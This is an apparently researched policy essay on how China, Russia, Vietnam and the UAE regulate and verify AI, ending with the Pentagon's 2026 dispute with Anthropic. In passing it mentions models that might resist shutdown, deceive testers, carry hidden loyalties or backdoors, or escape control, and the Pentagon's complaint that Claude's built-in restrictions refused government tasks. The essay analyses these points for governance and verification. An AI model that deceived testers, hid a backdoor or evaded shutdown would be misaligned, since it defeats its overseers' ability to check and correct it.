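Chinese readers can follow the foreign debate about AI escaping human control. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) describes a study of 61 mainland articles and posts about four Western essays that predict superintelligent AI within a few years. One was Dario Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology", which calls the Chinese Communist Party a threat. All four essays appeared to be freely accessible in China. Of the articles and posts, 85 percent took no position on the essays. Coverage of Amodei's essay and of "AI 2027", a scenario of a race between the United States and China, probably each reached more than a million readers.

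Chinese writers and editors mostly left out politics. Only 43 percent of the articles and posts, and 18 percent of those about Amodei's essay, mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial publisher, translated almost all of Amodei's essay but dropped the paragraph that singled out the Party as a threat. A headhunting firm replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". Another summary mentioned that people might misuse AI to seize power, but did not say that the essay was referring to the Chinese government.

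The study attributes these cuts mainly to self-censorship, because the originals were available and some writers did mention China directly. Editors may also have thought that readers cared more about technology than geopolitics. The sample may understate censorship, since a researcher who collects articles online cannot count those that censors have already deleted.

Prominent insiders can also voice alarm. Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, said at a state-backed internet conference in November 2025 that AI might take over most human work within 10 to 20 years and that he was pessimistic about its effect on society. The Party's journal, *Qiushi*, has since warned of risks to human survival.

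The permitted debate therefore covers loss of human control but largely leaves out the danger that a government might use obedient AI against its citizens. Engineers can learn from it why a model might resist shutdown, but they have less opportunity to discuss publicly whether the state should be able to order a lab to remove a safeguard, or how anyone would know if it had done so. The study did not examine criticism of particular Chinese labs, which is a harder test of what is permitted than summaries of foreign essays.

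### Why inspectors worry a ruler

An inspector may learn things that a ruler hides from his rivals and citizens as well as from foreign enemies. Saddam Hussein's Iraq secretly destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991 but obstructed United Nations inspectors for years afterwards. Gregory Koblentz argues in "Saddam Versus the Inspectors" (2018) that regime security explains much of this obstruction. Some of the organisations that had hidden the weapons also protected Saddam, so an inspector following the weapons would learn how he guarded himself. His fear of this was reasonable, given 1999 reports in American newspapers that the United States had used the inspections to eavesdrop on the units that protected him.

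A ruler's subordinates can also mislead inspectors. "Cheater's Dilemma" (Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes how Iraqi officials continued to hide or destroy evidence even when the leadership wanted more cooperation, which made Iraq appear to be keeping weapons it no longer had. *Time* reported that in 2003, hospital staff in Beijing drove SARS patients around in ambulances, or moved them to a hotel, while WHO experts visited. In 2021, the Chinese side would not give WHO experts the raw data on 174 early COVID-19 cases.

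Democracies also fear inspection. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020) that a check thorough enough to expose cheating often reveals enough to help the other side in a war. An insecure ruler has another reason to resist inspection, because domestic enemies would benefit from the same information. In the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests, Moscow offered at most three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. They settled on a treaty that needed no inspectors and allowed underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad.

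Soviet policy changed under Gorbachev, who accepted inspections of military exercises in September 1986, five months after Chernobyl, and of missile sites in 1987. Chinese leaders may not want to follow his example, since the Party blames his openness for the Soviet collapse. China does accept some foreign inspection. International inspectors have visited its chemical plants hundreds of times and can visit some of its civilian nuclear sites. But they check materials at sites China has declared, and learn little about how the Party governs.

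### Beijing's refusal to slow down

China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026, although Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI had agreed with it. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

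Beijing had reasons to refuse that were unrelated to inspectors. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) reports that Amodei also called in his essay for continued limits on selling advanced chips to China and warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world.

Chinese experts gave a similar answer at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December. Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, quotes Gao Wen, who directs a state laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, as saying "Development is paramount". Gao wanted regulation to make AI systems trustworthy without holding the technology back.

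*How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) reports two other explanations from specialists. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said that Chinese leaders see AI mainly as a way to improve many industries and, unlike many Americans, have not assumed that it will lead to machines smarter than people. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics said that Chinese labs do take the goal of building such machines seriously, but think they can borrow American solutions to alignment (making AI pursue the aims its developers intend) and security. Neither explanation involves fear of losing power. If Chorzempa is right, the labs have another reason not to slow down, because they expect others to do the hardest safety work.

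Washington did not want strict limits either. At the Shenzhen summit in November, Donald Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi Jinping called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

### The dialogue and the incident channel

US and Chinese officials discussed early warnings of AI threats in New York before Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. During the visit, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue",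 using Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese government called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The announcements are otherwise almost identical, and neither defines an incident.

The definition of an incident matters because the two governments worry about different things. Washington might use the channel to ask about a Chinese AI agent that had broken into American computers. Beijing could report a similar break-in, but under its broad idea of AI *anquan* it could also treat a flood of forged videos about Party leaders as an incident and ask Washington to stop it.

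Before the November summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. He and Xi nevertheless agreed in Shenzhen on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The only specific guardrail made public concerns human involvement in military decisions. Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence but not its definition. They expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

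An incident channel suits a secretive regime because its officials choose what to report. But the channel also depends on China's internal reporting, since Beijing cannot warn Washington about a runaway agent that a lab has hidden from the CAC. Even if everyone follows the rules for a major cybersecurity incident, the national CAC might not receive a report until five hours after a company discovers the problem, and no published rule sets a deadline for then telling the Americans. Chinese officials may also decline to talk in a crisis, as China's defence minister did when he refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

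### Checks that would reveal least

An agreement to limit AI development would need stronger evidence of compliance than a phone call. The main ways to get that evidence differ in how much they would reveal about China's government.

| Check | What it could establish | What it would expose about the regime |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and estimates of power use | Where large data centres are and roughly how big | Almost nothing |
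| A register of advanced chips | Whether chips have disappeared into secret sites | Industrial capacity and smuggled chips |
| Devices built into chips | Whether a chip has followed an agreed rule | Little, if the device only answers yes or no |
| Foreign tests of a model | What the model can do, and whether it obeys | Its political training and its weaknesses |
| A full audit of training data, code and logs | Whether developers have hidden a loyalty or an ability | Lists of forbidden subjects, and possibly police or military uses |

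In *Part III* of a study for ARIA, a British research funding agency, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose adding a small processor to each advanced AI chip that can verifiably report what the chip has done or will do. It could confirm, for instance, that a chip had not taken part in a training run above an agreed size, without disclosing the purpose of any run it did take part in.

Each side would suspect the other of putting a back door in the device. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the two blocs could design it together and justify every choice to each other. If they distrusted each other too much for that, each could make its own processor, and the chip would lock itself when the two processors gave different results. Aarne and Petrie think this duplication might raise the extra cost from about 5 percent to 10 percent of the chip's price.

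Inspectors would also have to check production. Aarne and Petrie propose taking apart a random sample, perhaps one chip in every thousand. If a cheat slips in *n* compromised chips, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 10 percent for 100 chips, 63 percent for 1,000 and 99 percent for 5,000. Sampling would therefore probably expose an attempt to equip a large secret data centre. It would be much less likely to catch someone smuggling out a finished model, which Aarne and Petrie say might take only one compromised chip.

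Beijing has already objected to chips with controls that foreigners might operate. In July 2025 the CAC summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips had back doors that could track or disable them. Nvidia denied that they did. A device that could switch off a chip remotely would let foreigners disable systems the Party relies on. Beijing could more easily accept a device that only recorded what the chip had done.

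Satellites and chip counts therefore pose the least risk to a regime's secrets, but they cannot show whether a model accepts a shutdown command or deceives its testers. The two governments could get some of this information by agreeing on the tests, running them on their own models and exchanging the results. This would fit the exchange of testing methods that Bessent described, but each government would have to trust that the other had tested its strongest model and reported honestly.

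Neither China nor the United States has offered to let the other's inspectors into its labs, and Washington has its own commercial and military secrets to protect. China's refusal alone would therefore be weak evidence for prediction 6. The duties to report to the state first and the silence about the central government's own systems support it more strongly. But the prediction is too strict about publication, since ROME's developers disclosed a loss of control they could have kept secret.

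Open-weight models already allow some outside inspection without any agreement. British and American evaluators tested Kimi K3 without needing permission from Chinese officials, and anyone can repeat such a test on a published model. But outsiders cannot test models that labs use only internally, and they will be able to test fewer of China's best models if Beijing begins to refuse export licences for them.

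## Other autocracies and a democratic comparison

China's AI rules may owe more to the country's particular conditions than to autocracy. China has several strong AI labs, a huge home market and censors who had policed the internet for about two decades before ChatGPT. Russia, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates each lack at least one of these, and their rulers fear different people. If coup-proofing explains AI policy, the six predictions should hold in those countries too.

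### Russia

Vladimir Putin, a personalist ruler, has already faced a mutiny by a contractor. In June 2023 Yevgeny Prigozhin, whose private company Wagner had supplied thousands of fighters for the war in Ukraine, sent a column towards Moscow during a feud with the defence ministry. He turned back within a day and died in a plane crash two months later. The state had let Prigozhin acquire his own troops, media outlets and public following, which, according to prediction 2, a ruler would prevent.

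No Russian AI developer is that independent. Sberbank, which is majority state-owned, makes the GigaChat models. Yandex, which makes YandexGPT, had a Dutch parent company until a group of Russian investors bought the business in 2024. In 2023, its co-founder Arkady Volozh, speaking from abroad, had condemned the invasion of Ukraine.

Russia's first federal AI law, which Putin signed in July 2026, covers models with at least one billion parameters. It creates two official categories, "sovereign" and "national". Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), a summary by a Russian law firm, lists three requirements that models in both categories must meet from March 2027:

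- the Russian state, or a Russian citizen with no other citizenship, controls more than half of the votes in the company that develops the model;
- the model runs and stores its data in Russian-owned data centres in Russia;
- the government has confirmed that the model complies with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

The developer of a sovereign model must also be able to repeat the whole training process. A national model may include foreign components with open-source licences. *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Denuo, gives the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek as examples.

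Repeatable training could help with both political and human control. A state that holds the data, the code and the starting values can rebuild a model if the company refuses an order. It can also compare the rebuilt model with the delivered one, which might reveal a secret change, although large training runs rarely give exactly the same result twice. A national model built on Qwen lacks these safeguards. The values check might show how the model describes the war in Ukraine, but would probably miss a backdoor in the original Qwen model.

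The values check is the law's most specific test. Developers must also take security measures, which the law does not specify, document the model's limits, and write rules for updating and retiring it. The emphasis on values fits the first half of prediction 1, that political tests come first. The second half, about audiences, fits poorly because the law uses a model's size as its criterion. Developers need the check only to obtain official status, which brings state support and access to government customers. Chatbots without that status can be offered to the public if they obey Russia's speech laws.

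Those laws already affect Russian chatbots. The Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found high rates of outright refusal in GigaChat and YandexGPT. In April 2026 a deputy minister, Alexander Shoitov, said that AI should have mechanisms to censor both questions and answers.

Russian authorities seem to worry most about foreign models. In March 2026 they proposed restricting ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to protect traditional values. Small Wars Journal's *AI and “Traditional Values” are Part of the Same Security Logic* (2026) traces this reasoning to Russian military publications, which have treated the formation of values as a battlefield since at least 2014. The Russian technology site CNews reported that by June the authorities had given up the ban and would not force businesses to switch to Russian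 models.

Russia could hardly have sustained the ban. Almost all of its major AI systems are based on foreign models, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026). The Atlantic Council adds that imports of AI-related chips in 2024 were 84 percent below their pre-war level, not counting some shipments through third countries. As in China in 2023, officials dropped an expensive requirement and kept the political one, which fits prediction 3. They made some of the other cuts for a different reason, after a presidential council on civil law objected that parts of the draft contradicted the Civil Code.

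Russia was one of four countries that voted against the UN resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023. It created a separate drone branch of its armed forces in 2025, but Ukraine had done so a year earlier, so the new branch is weak evidence that Putin fears his officers.

### Vietnam

Vietnam's Communist Party also governs alone, and its general secretary, To Lam, is a former minister of public security. The Party has long feared "peaceful evolution", its term for foreign influence that gradually ends its rule without a war. It also fears that Vietnam will remain a low-cost manufacturing base for foreign companies, and in December 2024 the Politburo put science and technology at the centre of its plans for growth.

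Vietnam's National Assembly adopted a general AI law in December 2025, and it took effect in March 2026. Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam can lead the way in AI regulatory system* (2026) describes it as the first comprehensive AI law in force in Southeast Asia. The law resembles the European Union's AI Act more than China's Interim Measures. It sorts systems by risk and, according to Viet Nam News' *Law on Artificial Intelligence (Part 3)* (2026), requires human supervision and the ability to intervene. The government lists 46 high-risk systems, according to a Viet Nam News report.

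This law does not require chatbots to pass a political exam. Vietnam controls speech through general laws, including a cybersecurity law that makes platforms remove anti-state content. The current version replaced the 2018 one in July 2026. A new data security law also bans using algorithms and AI to manipulate information in ways that undermine national security or public order, according to VietNamNet's *Vietnam bans AI-driven information manipulation that threatens public safety* (2026). Many Vietnamese use foreign chatbots, which a domestic exam would not reach unless the government also blocked them. In May 2025 the government ordered telecoms companies to block the messaging app Telegram.

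Prediction 4 fits Vietnam poorly because the country's law requires human supervision of systems that could harm people's health or rights, whether or not they threaten the state. The drafters probably took this requirement from European law, and a government that wants foreign investors has reason to adopt rules they already know. But the law exempts AI used only for defence, security or cryptography. The European act also exempts military and national security uses, but it covers the police and restricts their use of live facial recognition in public.

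The Party has little need to place agents inside Viettel, a large telecoms operator that also develops AI, because Viettel belongs to the defence ministry. In 2025 the government transferred another operator, MobiFone, to the Ministry of Public Security, so the army and the police each have their own network. This resembles the way some rulers maintain rival forces to prevent coups, but it may not have been planned for that purpose. Viettel dates from 1989, when the army ran many businesses, and MobiFone changed hands during a wider reorganisation of the state. Army ownership could even make the guardianship dilemma worse, since the generals would control useful AI systems as well as the weapons.

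### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates is a federation of seven monarchies, and the ruler of Abu Dhabi is its president. Only about a tenth of the residents are citizens, and the state provides for them generously, so the ruling families probably have less to fear from an uprising than from relatives and foreign powers. In 1987 the ruler of Sharjah, one of the emirates, lost power to his brother for several days until the other rulers restored him.

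At the end of 2025 the country had no general AI law, and its 2024 AI charter, which calls for human oversight, was not binding. Its speech rules do apply to AI. A 2021 law punishes people who spread rumours online, and in September 2025 the media regulator announced that nobody may use AI to depict national symbols or public figures without permission.

Abu Dhabi's ruling family directly controls G42, the main AI company in the United Arab Emirates. G42's chair, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, is the president's brother and national security adviser. A government institute in Abu Dhabi makes the open-weight Falcon models. This fits prediction 2 closely, although family members also run investment funds and other state companies.

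The Emirates depend on the United States for advanced chips. In April 2024 Microsoft invested 1.5 billion dollars in G42, which had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems, and Microsoft's president joined the board. In November 2025 the US government allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips if it met security and reporting requirements. Prediction 6 is that an autocracy will resist such foreign scrutiny, but G42 had to accept it to buy the chips. The requirements mainly concern the risk that chips or computing power will reach China, so complying with them reveals little about how the family governs.

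The Emirates also seem less worried than China about giving AI a role in government. In June 2025 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid of Dubai, announced that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026. Ministers who come to rely on its advice could passively lose control.

Emirati rulers also hire foreigners, an older way to get guards who are unlikely to seize power. Mike Hindmarsh, a retired Australian general, commanded the Presidential Guard for years. A foreign officer has no local tribe or political following, so these rulers may have less reason than Xi or Putin to replace soldiers with machines.

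| Prediction | Russia | Vietnam | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Political tests come first for public systems | Partly: a values check, but only for official status | No: general speech laws | No: general speech laws |
| 2. Agents inside labs, and dependent labs | Yes: state or loyal owners | Yes: army and police own major technology companies | Yes: the president's brother chairs G42 |
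| 3. Controls loosen under foreign competition | Partly: ban on foreign AI dropped | Unclear: the law is too new | Unclear: controls on developers were light from the start |
| 4. Attention to loss of human control where it threatens the state | Little sign of attention | No: the duty covers ordinary harms too | No: the cabinet invited an AI adviser |
| 5. Machines that cannot mutiny, under central command | Partly: rejects limits on autonomous weapons | Unclear | Unclear: foreign officers are an alternative |
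| 6. Bad news stays inside, inspectors stay out | Unclear: the law is too new | Partly: companies report serious incidents to the state | Partly: accepts American conditions on chips |

Only prediction 2 holds in all three countries, and ordinary state ownership explains it nearly as well, because these governments also control banks, energy companies or telecoms operators. Autocracy does not automatically lead to political exams for chatbots. Such exams work only if the regime has domestic chatbots that people want to use and keeps foreign ones out.

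### Comparisons across more countries

Three cases are too few to separate the effect of regime type from the effects of wealth, war and imitation. Larger comparisons can help, though the three studies below examine how governments use AI, not how they regulate it.

Steven Feldstein's *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019) covered 176 countries and found that at least 75 used AI for surveillance. The share was 51 percent among advanced democracies and 37 percent among closed autocracies. Democracies tend to be richer, so they can buy more technology. Feldstein also did not separate lawful uses from abusive ones.

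*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. Their AI imports from the United States showed no such pattern.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* began with the hypothesis that the features that enable repression would differ significantly between regimes. It compared six systems, including facial recognition in Moscow, a police data platform in China, live facial recognition vans in Britain and number-plate readers in the United States. It found the same kinds of features in democracies and autocracies, such as pooled government data and human checks that users ignored, though in different combinations. Because it covered only one system per country, chosen partly because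 enough public information existed, the study can show that a feature occurs in democracies but not how often.

Guo and Zhang compared policy texts, but China was the only autocracy they included. A better test would code the laws of several dozen countries and account for rules copied from elsewhere. A rule copied from the EU, as Vietnam's rule on human supervision seems to be, is weak evidence of what a government fears.

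### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government treated Anthropic, an American AI company, as a danger to national security. American intelligence and defence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that would allow it to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

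The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it, accusing the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

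Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the justification, warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He said the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". This resembles the fear of hidden loyalties that Davidson and colleagues describe. But no one disputed in court that Anthropic cannot see, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, or that the Pentagon tests each model before using it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Some risk remains because tests before use can miss a well-hidden behaviour in any company's model.

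Two courts reviewed the designation under different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled that Anthropic did not fit the definition of a supply-chain risk in the first law, which concerns sabotage by "an adversary", and that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one under a 2018 law on federal purchasing, which covers manipulation by "any person".

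In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority reasoned that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. A dispute about an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. The majority thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

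An army has good reason to avoid a tool that might refuse a task in battle. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argued that the California ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

Other evidence suggests that officials mainly wanted Anthropic to give way. In the California case, the government cited Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but these involved the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The Pentagon could have ended the relationship through normal purchasing channels, as Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, points out. The day after Hegseth formally designated the company, Michael told its chief executive, Dario Amodei, by email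 that they were "very close" to an agreement. By April, agencies were discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model.

The courts gave Anthropic only part of what it wanted. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reports that the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during a conflict. The September ruling keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain, but the California court found the wider ban on contractors unlawful. The lawsuit also forced the government to produce its four-page justification and its emails. Jack Ma had no comparable way to make Chinese regulators defend their decision to halt Ant's share sale.

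Publicity both helped and hurt Anthropic. Michael counted its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for the designation, and the California court relied on this when it found retaliation. The court also used Trump's and Hegseth's own posts as evidence. But journalists published an internal memo in which Amodei accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about a rival contract, and he publicly apologised for its tone. Anthropic's supporters could speak openly, and employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google, retired military officers and 149 former judges filed briefs on its side.

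The midterm elections were held in November 2026, after both rulings, so they could not have affected either one. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and from January their committee chairs can summon officials to explain the designation. Trump's term ends in January 2029. An American company that defies a president can hope to outlast his time in office, while a Chinese company has to assume that the Party will still be in power.

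Autocrats are therefore not alone in fearing AI companies, but American officials feared something narrower than a coup. Hegseth complained that a supplier could limit what the armed forces did. The consequences were also milder than in China. Amodei kept control of his company and was discussing Mythos with senior White House officials within two months. The American government also has political preferences about chatbots. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met a standard of "ideological neutrality", though the order did not restrict which models the public could use.

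In this dispute, a democratic government's wish for control worked against a limit on autonomous weapons. Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and the Pentagon wanted to make that judgement itself. Hegseth replied that the president and the American people should decide, not "unelected tech executives". His argument is stronger in a country where voters can remove the president than in Russia or China.
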